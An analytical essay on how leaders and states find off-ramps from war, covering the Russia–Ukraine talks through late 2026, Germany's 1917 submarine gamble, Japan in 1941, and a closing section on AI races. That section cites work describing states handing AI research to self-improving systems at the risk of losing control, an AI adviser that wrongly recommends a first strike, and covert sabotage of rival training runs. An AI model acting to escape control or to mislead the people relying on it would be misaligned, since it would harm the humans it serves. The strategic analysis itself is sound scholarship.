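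Participants disagree about why the talks failed. Putin blames the West, especially Boris Johnson, who visited Kyiv on 9 April. Davyd Arakhamia, who led the Ukrainian delegation, said in 2023 that Johnson had advised the Ukrainians to sign nothing and keep fighting. But Arakhamia also said that Ukraine did not trust Russia to keep its word, and Johnson denies wrecking a deal. Russian troops had also killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. The discovery of the bodies hardened Ukrainian opinion, although the negotiators continued for about two weeks afterwards.

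In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, political scientist Samuel Charap and historian Sergey Radchenko reviewed the draft agreements from the 2022 peace talks between Russia and Ukraine and found no single cause for the talks' failure. Western governments were reluctant to promise to fight for Ukraine, and the Russian retreat from Kyiv had made Ukrainians more hopeful that they could win.

These talks count against Applebaum's claim that Putin was not looking for a way out. While his army was failing outside Kyiv, his negotiators discussed Ukrainian membership of the European Union and even the status of Crimea. They may have been stalling, and Putin never showed that he would have signed. But the drafts mainly lacked security for Ukraine. Western commentators focused on what Putin feared, and much less on whether Ukraine could trust the deal.

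Hoffman raised this problem in January 2023, when he sketched a possible settlement. Ukraine would recover the four annexed regions, stay out of NATO and recognise Russian control of Crimea. He admitted that these terms crossed both governments' red lines. He also cited Dan Reiter's finding that wars are hard to end unless each side believes the other will keep its word. Russia had already broken its 1994 promise in Budapest to respect Ukraine's borders and the Minsk agreements that followed its first attack on the Donbas.

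### What Russians say they would accept

Opinion polls mostly suggest that Putin could end the war without a revolt. In the Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в сентябре 2026 года* (2026), most respondents said they would support Putin if he decided to end the conflict "this week". Inshe TV's *У РФ армію у війні підтримують 70%* (2026) puts Levada's figure at 81 per cent, 19 points more than in May 2023.

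Support fell to 35 per cent if ending the war meant giving back the annexed territory, and 51 per cent were opposed, the lowest share Levada had recorded and down 13 points since February 2025. In UNIAN's *94% of Russians Refuse to Accept Responsibility for the Destruction in Ukraine*, Levada sociologist Alexei Levinson explained the resistance in terms of face. For many Russians, he said, returning the land would mean admitting that their country had lost and had been on the wrong side.

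(UNIAN was reporting a conference talk by Levinson, in which he also gave figures by age. Between 43 and 50 per cent of young people would accept an end to the war that returned the territory, compared with 25 to 30 per cent of people over 65.)

Neither of Levada's questions quite matches the choice Putin faces. Ukraine and its European allies have proposed talks that start from the current front line, so Russia would not have to return the territory it holds before a ceasefire. Putin would, however, have to give up his claim to land he has annexed but never captured. Levada's figures suggest he could probably persuade the public to accept this, since about eight in ten respondents said they would back him if he simply stopped the war, though some of them may have been imagining a victory.

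Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в октябре 2026 года* (2026) found that 65 per cent of respondents wanted peace talks and 26 per cent wanted to fight on, yet 69 per cent also supported the army's actions in Ukraine. These figures need some care, because Russia is a wartime dictatorship where people can go to prison for criticising the army, and Levada interviewed its 1,601 respondents in their homes. Many Russians probably agree with whatever they think Putin has decided, which helps him, because they would presumably agree with a retreat too. In Moscow, where the people who could threaten him live, 52 per cent wanted to keep fighting, but a poll of Muscovites is a poor guide to what his generals and security chiefs want.

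### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 promising a quick peace, and his envoys have since tried several kinds of off-ramp. The table compares their main ideas with those of Russia, Ukraine and the Europeans.

| Date | Source of the proposal | Territory | Ukraine's security |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Russia | Recognition of Russia's annexations | Permanent neutrality, a smaller army, no foreign troops |
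| December 2025 | Ukraine, after talks with the United States | Both armies leave the Ukrainian-held part of the Donbas, which becomes a free economic zone | International forces watch over the zone |
| June 2026 | Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany | Talks start from the current front line | No change of borders by force |
| Early November 2026 | American negotiators | New regional boundaries that let Russia claim all of Donetsk and Luhansk | Guarantees modelled on NATO's |
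| Mid-November 2026 | American negotiators, as a question | Ukraine leaves the Donbas | NATO membership |

In August 2025 Trump said publicly that Ukraine would not join NATO. This gave Putin much of what he said he had invaded to get, without any negotiation, but the war went on. Watling's warning about conceding before talks had come true, although Putin also had reason to doubt that a later president would feel bound by Trump's remark.

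Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus and Putin's closest ally, claims that a deal was near that winter. He told the French magazine *Le Point* that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had agreed on a demilitarised zone and a halt to the fighting along the front, but that a drone attack on Putin's residence on 29 December 2025 convinced Putin he could not trust the other side. Ukraine denied attacking the residence, and nobody has corroborated Lukashenko's story. Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"*, which relays the interview, notes that the December draft left control of territory unresolved. Zelensky also wanted a referendum on the economic zone, after a ceasefire of at least 60 days.

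Three-way talks broke off in February 2026 and resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November. By then, CNA reported, Russian advances had slowed throughout the year, but Russia's demands had still grown. Averre (2026), in *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan*, compared them with the drafts that Moscow sent to Washington and NATO before the invasion. Russia repeated its old demands about NATO's expansion and now also wanted four Ukrainian regions and limits on Ukraine's army. Averre cites an American estimate that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including as many as 450,000 dead.

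The most ingenious proposal was to redraw the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk. American negotiators suggested it, according to a report in *The Economist* cited in Meduza's *US proposed Ukraine redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). The Ukrainian news site NV explained that if Ukraine reassigned the cities it still held there to neighbouring regions, Russia could claim full control of Donetsk and Luhansk without receiving those cities. The plan addressed the difficulty Putin had created by annexing land he did not hold, while giving him almost nothing of substance. Ukraine reportedly turned it down.

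On 12 November Putin received Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, and the Kremlin televised a long part of the conversation. He refused to soften his territorial demands and rejected a demilitarised "grey" zone. "For us, there is only one line of demarcation: the state border," he said, adding that Russia would treat foreign peacekeepers as legitimate targets. Speaking on television made a later compromise more embarrassing for him, which a leader quietly looking for an exit would normally avoid, though a leader holding out for a better offer might do the same.

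Putin offered a short truce in Kostyantynivka, a ruined city in Donetsk, so that civilians could leave. An adviser to Zelensky replied that Russia had used a similar truce in October to bring in equipment and fresh troops.

That week the Americans also asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO. Zelensky described this as a question rather than a firm proposal (Percival, 2026, *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off*). He ruled out recognising Russian ownership of the land or writing neutrality into the constitution. He said he had "no right to make that decision" alone, but would put a serious package of guarantees to the Ukrainian people (CBS News, *U.S. floated exchanging Ukrainian territory for NATO membership, Zelensky says*).

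The exchange resembles the one Crook imagined in 2022, except that Ukraine would now have to surrender cities its army still holds. It would give Ukraine the safety that the Istanbul drafts lacked. Putin would get land but would have to accept Ukraine's membership in NATO, which he says he went to war to prevent.

The objection that outsiders were offering Russia what was not theirs to give has weakened in one respect, because Zelensky himself is now prepared to stop at the front line, which he calls a "very major compromise". The objection still applies in full to the rest of the Donbas.

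By early December the envoys had made little progress. Zelensky said on 19 November that Russia had rejected limited truces covering energy and the Black Sea. Russia had earlier accepted that Europeans might join the next round, but on 29 November Putin's spokesman complained that their talk of sending troops amounted to continuing the war (*Kremlin says Europe hindering Ukraine peace prospects*, 2026). Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, declined an invitation to Moscow and repeated her demand for a ceasefire first, which Russia's foreign minister had already called a dead end. UA.News' *Ushakov confirmed Russia's secret contacts with European representatives* reported that Moscow was also talking privately to some Europeans and that another round of talks was possible before Christmas.

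On 3 December, Witkoff and Kushner met the national security advisers of Britain, France and Germany in Washington. Kushner spoke of "significant progress", but Fakti.bg's *Witkoff and Kushner Discussed Ending the War with Three Countries* noted that they announced no terms, guarantees or date for further talks. Russia was bombing Kyiv in daylight that week, and five people died there on the day of the meeting.

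### Whether Putin can afford peace

Many of Putin's critics conclude that no terms would satisfy him. William Dixon, in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*, argues that his rule "now depends on war". Putin has staked his legitimacy on subduing Ukraine and is raising military spending by 27 per cent in 2027. A settlement short of victory would let Russians take stock of what they had lost in the war. On this view, he attends talks because they divide Washington from Europe, delay new sanctions and make him look reasonable without a ceasefire.

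Volodymyr Ohryzko, a former Ukrainian foreign minister, went further, telling the Ukrainian site Glavred that any peace would be the end of Putin and his regime because Russians would start asking who was to blame.

If Ohryzko and Dixon are right, Putin is cornered in the strict sense, because peace would threaten him. A face-saving formula would help him no more than it would help the invented president who expected to go on trial. But Ohryzko and Dixon infer Putin's fears from his refusals and treat his willingness to talk as a tactic, so it is hard to see what he could do, short of signing a treaty, that would count against their theory. Levada's polls do count against it a little. So does Putin's survival after the defeat at Kherson, which should have been very dangerous for him if his authority rested on winning.

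Western intelligence services are divided too. The *New York Times* reported in November that they expected Putin to fight at least until the end of winter, according to UA.News' *Western intelligence agencies have learned of Putin's plans*. One service believes that the war gives him a sense of purpose and that he has to declare victory to keep power. According to at least one other assessment, he would end the war in exchange for the whole of the Donbas and a promise that Ukraine will never join NATO. Some European officials suspect that he is waiting for the 2027 elections to weaken support for Ukraine.

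Putin's conduct is consistent with either wanting no off-ramp or not having been offered a good enough one. In either case, he would refuse to settle along the front line. He would also reject a local truce, since bombing power stations through the winter is his main way to get better terms.

Offering Putin more could show whether he is willing to settle, but an offer large enough to answer that question would no longer be much of an off-ramp. If Ukraine agreed to give up the rest of the Donbas and its hopes of joining NATO, and Putin accepted, he would have shown that he was willing to settle, but he would also have won land that his army failed to take. If he refused, Ukraine would already have made the concession, and the next round of talks would probably start from there.

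Thomas Graham, in *Trump's Putin Overtures Deserve Criticism. But Outrage Won't End the Ukraine War*, expects Russia to keep most of the land it has seized. He thinks the West should aim to leave Russia in a worse strategic position than before, beside an independent Ukraine that is gradually joining Europe's defences. That requires weapons and intelligence for Ukraine as well as talks with Moscow. This policy does not depend on knowing Putin's intentions, because Western support shows him that better terms are not coming if he is waiting for them, and limits what he can achieve by fighting if he needs the war.

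The coming winter may provide some evidence for or against the theory that Putin cannot risk peace. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, said in Fakti.bg's *Sikorski: Putin hopes to break Ukraine over the winter* that Putin might negotiate seriously only once he had failed to break the Ukrainians. If Ukraine gets through to the spring and Putin still refuses to stop at the front line, the theory will look stronger. That would not prove it, because France elects a new president that spring and Putin may want to wait for the result.

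## Whether states gamble as leaders do

Some of Putin's critics think he could not survive a peace, though Russia could and might do rather well out of it. If they are right, Putin is desperate and controls a state that is not, and a successor who bore no blame for the war might end it within weeks.

A country can also face a danger that changing its leader would not remove. If it is about to weaken and cannot trust its rival to leave it alone afterwards, any new leader will face the same choice. Both this danger and a leader's fear of prison can lead to an attack that looks reckless, but they call for different off-ramps. An amnesty can address the leader's fear, but a country in decline needs a treaty that protects it.

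### Leaders who will be punished for any defeat

Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, looked at what happens to leaders after a war to explain why some governments keep fighting wars they are losing. A defeated leader may stay in power, lose it, or lose it and then face exile, prison or death. A leader's willingness to settle depends on whether he would fare better after a small defeat than a large one.

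A dictator can often survive a modest defeat by repressing his opponents, but a disastrous one gives them a chance to overthrow him, so he has reason to settle before it comes to that. An elected leader may lose office after either kind of defeat, but he faces no further punishment. Goemans expects the most trouble from mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power and shut much of the population out of it. Their leaders can expect punishment whether they lose moderately or disastrously. Further defeats do the country great harm but add almost nothing to that punishment, so these leaders gamble for resurrection, fighting on in the hope of victory when the country would do better to settle.

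A companion article, *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000), found that wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when the loser is a mixed regime. Such regimes may differ from others in more than their leaders' prospects, so this pattern alone does not prove that leaders prolong wars to protect themselves. Two later studies examine that motive more closely. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) argue that leaders will concede more for peace when they would suffer less from losing office, and report that their model successfully predicts which non-democratic regimes get into wars. Prorok (2013) similarly argues that in civil wars, leaders whom people hold responsible for starting the war have a motive to prolong it, whereas leaders who can plausibly blame someone else are freer to settle. If so, replacing the leader can provide an off-ramp.

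### Germany's submarines in 1917

Imperial Germany, one of the cases in *War and Punishment*, was a mixed regime. Adult men elected the Reichstag, but the Kaiser appointed the government, and landowners, industrialists and generals had far more influence over it than voters did.

By December 1916 Germany was stuck in a war of attrition and short of food. Its government proposed peace talks on 12 December. Ten days later Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, sent Field Marshal Hindenburg a memorandum (Holtzendorff, 1916). Holtzendorff wanted submarines to sink any ship supplying Britain, including neutral ships, and he promised that Britain would sue for peace within five months.

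Holtzendorff estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and fear would keep two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping in port. Britain would therefore lose 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent, compared with only about 18 per cent in the same time under the existing, restricted campaign. He thought the British lacked the discipline to overcome the shortage by rationing. The new campaign would probably bring the United States into the war, but he expected few American troops to arrive because there would be too few ships to carry them.

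He called the opportunity Germany's last, "so far as can be foreseen". On 8 January Hindenburg declared that the situation "cannot get any worse", and the next day a meeting at army headquarters approved the campaign, which began on 1 February. The submarines sank the tonnage Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain held out. The United States declared war in April and eventually sent about two million soldiers to Europe.

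The documents only partly fit the theory of gambling for resurrection, though Holtzendorff's plan looks like a textbook case. He argued entirely from Germany's future "as a world Power" and never mentioned what might happen to the Kaiser or the generals, though he was unlikely to tell a field marshal that they might both be ruined. He also didn't think the plan was a long shot, since he promised "an absolute certainty of success". The historian Holger Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, describes a victory guaranteed by "slide-rule calculations". People who badly need a plan to work are poor judges of it, and this may be how most real gambles of this kind come about.

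German History in Documents and Images' *Erich Ludendorff vs. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg* describes Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, forcing the campaign through over the objections of the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. His opposition counts against the idea that any German leader would have made the same choice. But in *Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg's Address to the Reichstag* (Bethmann-Hollweg, 1917), he defended the decision on the grounds that the enemy had declined to negotiate. That was true, though the December offer had named no terms, so Germany never learned what a modest peace would have required, and leaders who expected even a modest defeat to ruin them would have had little reason to find out.

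The punishments, when they came, were uneven. The Kaiser fled to the Netherlands and Ludendorff to Sweden, but Germans elected Hindenburg president in 1925.

### Countries that expect to be weaker later

Holtzendorff's worry about Germany's future illustrates the other source of desperation, the commitment problem, which is one of the two obstacles to a peaceful bargain that Fearon identified. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

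The following numbers are only an illustration. Two states divide something worth 100 in each of ten periods. They are equally strong today, but from the second period on one of them will be much weaker. If it fights now, it can expect 50 a period, less a single cost of 20 for the war:

10 × 50 − 20 = 480.

If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole 100. After that its rival will be strong enough to hold it to 20 a period:

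100 + 9 × 20 = 280.

The rival has offered everything there is to give today and is still 200 short. A dependable share of about 42 in each of the nine later periods, on top of the 100 now, would close the gap. The rival would also gain, since it would expect about 520 from keeping that promise and 480 from fighting, if the war cost both states the same. But once the rival is strong, it can cut the other state's share from 42 back to 20, and both governments can see this coming.

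The rival could promise up to 46.7 in each later period before it would rather fight today. If a broken promise would leave the weaker state with 20 a period from then on, that state should accept only if it thinks the promise has at least a five-in-six chance of holding from the start. With an even split in every period and no initial gift, it would need to be about 93 per cent sure. A generous initial gift can therefore make a somewhat less reliable guarantee acceptable, but it cannot replace the guarantee.

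How quickly the rival pulls ahead also matters. If it took four periods and handed over the full 100 in each, waiting would be worth 520, and the weaker state would have no reason to fight.

The war in this example is an even contest, and the country does better by fighting than by accepting the peace on offer. A new leader would reach the same conclusion.

### The commitment problem in a laboratory

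Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested whether people behave this way. His dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013), describes the experiments in detail. Seventy Harvard students bargained in anonymous pairs over a prize of 10 points, for small sums of money. In each game, player A made a demand, and player B accepted it or went to war. A war in the first stage left each player with 3 points. By the second stage A had grown stronger, so a war left A with 5 points and B with 1.

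In some games A's first demand was binding. In the others A could raise it in the second stage, so B could expect about 1 point from waiting, compared with 3 from fighting at once. Quek also varied whether the players knew each other's cost of war. The table shows how many games ended in war.

| | Both costs known | Only one's own cost known |
|---|---|---|
| First demand binding | 17% | 23% |
| First demand could change | 63% | 55% |

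Taking away the binding promise roughly tripled the number of wars. After five rounds Quek swapped the groups' conditions, and their behaviour changed accordingly. When stronger players were free to break an agreement, they did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Hiding the costs of war made no significant difference. But Quek tested only modest costs, so private information may still matter when a war could be ruinous.

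In theory, when the costs were known, every game without a binding promise should have ended in war. More than a third did not, so some players trusted opponents who stood to gain by cheating them, or at least took the risk.

Quek's student players had no office to lose, so his experiment removes the leader's personal motive and leaves only the state's. He argues that the effect would probably be larger in real crises, where more is at stake. That may be true, but frightened governments might also look harder for a way around the problem. His players could choose only between a promise that a computer enforced and one that nobody enforced, while real guarantees nearly always fall somewhere in between.

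### Japan in 1941

Quek then looked for the same reasoning in the records of the conferences where Japan's leaders decided to attack the United States. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and depended on imported oil. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil.

The records cover meetings before and after the embargo. At the imperial conference of 2 July, which came before it, Japan's leaders accepted that their plans might lead to war with Britain and America, but nobody proposed starting one. The president of the Privy Council summed up the agreed position as "we will try our best to avoid a clash".

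By September 1941, Navy Chief of Staff Nagano Osami was telling colleagues that Japan was getting weaker and its enemy stronger. He thought Japan could win now but that the chance would pass. The head of the planning board reported that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. According to a briefing paper, if Japan gave way, a stronger America was "sure to demand more and more concessions". In November Tojo Hideki, by then prime minister, feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it "just sat tight".

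Konoye Fumimaro resigned as prime minister in October, and the emperor had Tojo's new cabinet reconsider the question from the beginning. It reached much the same conclusion. This is what one would expect if the country's position was driving the decision, but Tojo was not new to the question. As war minister, he had helped bring Konoye down by refusing to agree to a withdrawal from China.

Quek acknowledges that the records are biased, because an army representative took the notes. Officers speaking before the emperor would also naturally have talked about the empire's survival rather than their service's budget or their fear of assassination. And Japan had brought the embargo on itself by expanding before anyone had threatened its oil.

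A further difficulty is that *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) counts both Japan and Germany in the Second World War as weak but rising states, which the standard model predicts will keep the peace while they grow. The two accounts may be compatible if Japan was rising only while other countries sold it fuel. But then the important fact about its position was its dependence on a rival, which would have left it vulnerable even without an embargo.

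### Whether milder American terms would have averted the war

In late November 1941 Secretary of State Cordell Hull drafted a three-month truce. Under it, Japan would leave southern Indochina, and the United States would sell it a limited amount of oil for civilian use. China protested, Churchill was uneasy, and reports arrived that Japanese troopships were heading south. Hull dropped the draft and, in a note on 26 November, called for Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina.

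The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1958 that Washington could have reached a limited settlement if it had not insisted on its demands over China. Herbert Feis, a former State Department adviser, had earlier been more pessimistic about the talks, seeing Konoye as bound by terms that his own conferences had fixed.

By the logic of the worked example, Hull's truce offered Japan a gift in the present. Japan would have received oil for three months without knowing what the United States would do in the fourth. The American navy would also have kept growing, and Japanese planners expected it to overtake theirs after the autumn of 1942. A large stockpile would have been much more reassuring than a monthly ration, because Washington could not have taken it back once it was delivered. But it would also have fuelled the Japanese fleet. Any concession solid enough to reassure Japan would have made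 it more dangerous, which was a good reason for Washington not to offer one.

The better argument for a truce is that it would have given Japan's leaders time to change their minds. In early December the Soviet army drove the Germans back from Moscow, and a Japanese cabinet still deliberating in January would have had to wonder whether it was about to join the losing side. The worked example leaves this out because both governments in it already know what the future holds.

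Japan's September conference had aimed to complete preparations for war by late October, and the November one set the war for early December. Foreign Minister Togo complained that Japan's own deadlines left little time for diplomacy. Quek tried to measure the effect of such haste in a laboratory game. When the balance of power shifted after 30 seconds instead of 60, wars rose from 56 to 88 per cent of games, but the difference was not statistically significant when he used later rounds from one of the sessions. He concludes that nobody can know whether a looser deadline would have produced a bargain in 1941. Milder terms would quite possibly have postponed the war, but the case that they would have prevented it is weaker, because they offered so little about the years that frightened Japan most.

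### Whether a state can be afraid

One objection to describing states as frightened is that they have no feelings and no face to save. Nagano and Tojo themselves were afraid, and each had a career, a service and a reputation to protect. On this view, "national decline" is a euphemism for the worries of the leaders making the decisions.

Only people feel fear, as the objection says, but many people can share the same fear and pass it on to their successors. Tojo did not have to explain to the conference why becoming a third-class nation was intolerable, and Holtzendorff assumed that Germany must remain a world power. A leader who rejected these beliefs would have had trouble finding colleagues willing to serve under him.

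Quek and Mark Bell surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, in a study summarised by the University of Hong Kong. Reminding respondents of reasons to be less afraid, such as the two countries' economic ties or the fact that each side's precautions alarm the other, did little to make the rival seem less threatening. Another of Quek's surveys found that Americans' national pride rests largely on ideas and Chinese pride more on material things, so the same loss of wealth or power might not hurt both publics equally.

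Shared beliefs can also be wrong. Japan's leaders in 1941 were right that their military position was about to deteriorate, but they mistakenly thought the country could not live with the result. Japan lost its empire in 1945 and later became one of the richest countries in the world.

### Safety for a leader, guarantees for a state

A leader who is gambling for himself needs both a story to tell his supporters and personal safety, perhaps through an amnesty or a deal with the rivals who would otherwise put him on trial. He can get these without his opponent giving up anything of strategic value.

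For a declining state, the off-ramp has to limit what the rival will be able to do when it is stronger. Promises of goodwill are not enough. Limits on forces, inspections and third parties with something to lose come closer to being enough, particularly if a breach would show early enough for the declining state to respond.

The United States and Japan once had such an arrangement. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3 and stopped the United States from fortifying its bases in the Philippines and Guam. The treaty protected Japan's future power reasonably well, because Japan had a fraction of America's industry and the United States could easily have outbuilt it without a treaty. But it did little to protect Japan's face. Many Japanese naval officers saw the smaller number as a badge of inferiority, and in 1934 Japan gave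 notice that it would leave.

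## Off-ramps for a state that fears losing an AI race

The Washington treaty gave Japan some safety while it lasted, because battleships took years to build and foreigners could count them. A government that fears losing a race in artificial intelligence has neither advantage. It may not know how far ahead its rival is, and it may think a lead of a few months could become permanent. Whoever led it, its position would then look like Japan's in 1941, bearable for now but about to get much worse.

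The fear is mostly about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. Experts disagree about whether it would let one state dominate the others, but a government that believes it would may act on that belief. Nobody has yet seen a state take or refuse an off-ramp from an AI race, so the evidence consists of mathematical models, strategists' arguments and the history of nuclear technology.

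### What an AI gamble would look like

A state that is losing an AI race could deploy a new system before its engineers have finished testing it, or let a system it does not trust make decisions that officers normally make. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of an AI adviser that misreads intelligence, concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. Governments have traded control for speed before. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war.

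The same state could hand its AI research over to AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. A state makes 10,000 copies and lets them design their own successors. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, the state would get ten years of progress in one. They think a state that tried this at full speed would probably lose control of the result, and that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if they would otherwise lose to a rival. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept only a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

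A losing state could also attack its rival's AI programme by hacking it or bombing the data centres that train and run its systems.

A government can gamble even when it is not behind in the race, and without considering the gamble reckless. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about national survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

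A state that fears losing an AI race might bomb a rival's data centre or skip its own safety tests. The rival would see the bombing but may never learn about the skipped tests, so threats of punishment do little to deter risks that are hard to detect. An off-ramp would have to give the losing state less reason to take those risks.

### How race models treat a laggard

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of an AI race. Each team's skill is drawn at random between zero and a set maximum. The team then chooses a precaution level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's precaution level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

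Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (enmity × number of teams),

or zero if that is negative. The table gives the results of this formula, and of the model's formulas for better-informed teams, when μ is 1.

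| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. Information about the teams' skill makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on precautions to make up for it, and a leader that can see a close rival does the same. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the AI it builds causes a disaster four times in five. A team far behind does no harm in this case, because the leader can ignore it.

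A later model is more encouraging for governments that want to inspect each other's AI programmes. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, public information about capabilities was safer than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory, which is the kind of race that people who worry about superintelligence expect.

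The state that is behind plays a more dangerous role in Stafford and colleagues' model, in which two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the state that loses the race loses less than 1, and the winner loses nothing.

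The laggard deploys what it has if the two states are very hostile and its technology has a decent chance of winning. Otherwise it waits. In the very hostile case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance with less risk. The leader may also take more risks when it faces a desperate laggard, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

A one-move version of the laggard's choice, with invented numbers, shows where an off-ramp could help. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 19 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 per cent chance of losing anyway. If losing costs half as much as a disaster, waiting is worth −0.5 and gambling is worth

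0.11 × (−1) + 0.70 × (−0.5) = −0.46,

so it gambles. If losing cost only 0.3, waiting would be worth −0.3 and gambling −0.32, and it would wait.

The leader can therefore prevent the gamble by making defeat less terrible. Suppose it promises to treat the loser well enough to reduce the harm of losing from 0.5 to 0.2, but only if the loser has not gambled. The laggard will wait if it thinks there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that the leader will keep its word. If the promise also covered a loser that had gambled, the laggard would need to be about 44 per cent sure. The conditional promise works much better because gambling would forfeit the better treatment. But if the laggard's technology gave it a 39 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it would need to be 47 per cent sure of even the conditional promise.

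Offering better safety techniques to a state that is behind can backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity set at 0.3, the states avoid the most powerful version of the technology when its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 per cent, but always use it when the chance is below about 17 per cent. Cutting the risk from 21 per cent to 16 could therefore make the race more dangerous overall, because the states would start using that version. Very hostile states may use it even at the higher risk, in which case making it safer helps. This supports sharing safety research between serious rivals, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests they have reason to do so. The precedent is the American decision to share information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

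Both race models assume that each side would rather lose than cause a disaster. A ruler who expects to be killed if his state loses may not share that preference, and neither model describes what he would do.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stop the race with threats. They argue that a state will disable a rival's project before it produces a superintelligence, because the state's survival is in danger whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps it. Since every major power can expect this, none should attempt to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the strongest AI powers.

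A state could start by spying on its rival, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack the power and cooling of the rival's data centres. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading state could not easily protect itself. Burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

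A lagging state that can stop its rival from winning an AI race no longer has to win it, so it has less reason to cut corners. But the leader then needs a way to retreat instead. If the leader halts a project because another state has threatened to wreck it, it will appear to have obeyed an ultimatum, and it may worry that the other state will use the pause to overtake it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states distinguish projects that could upset the balance of power from ordinary AI services, and let inspectors confirm which is which. They suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, so foreigners would not see its secrets. A state that gave up its bid for dominance could then keep its civilian AI industry. But it would still have to trust a rival that had spent years learning how to break into its data centres, and the survey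 experiments on China and Japan suggest that a strong rival's assurances are harder to believe.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, doubts that the threat would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because progress has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. The threat might even speed up the race, since a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack. He expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which would make a war by mistake more likely.

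Mazarr's points about intelligence and thresholds are strong. His point about hundreds of targets is weaker against covert sabotage, which could damage one important training run without destroying a country's whole AI industry. But covert sabotage cannot deter a state that does not know it has been attacked, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide.

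### Why a race could lead to war without a doctrine of sabotage

Dropping the doctrine would not remove the temptation to attack. Supporters of an American crash programme believe that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, and reason that China and Russia would then see the programme as a threat to their survival, because it could make their nuclear deterrents useless. The two states might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons.

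The United States has three possible ways to avoid an attack by a rival that fears losing the race, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, which would be hard for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Spying adds a further difficulty, because China could erase the American lead by stealing research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

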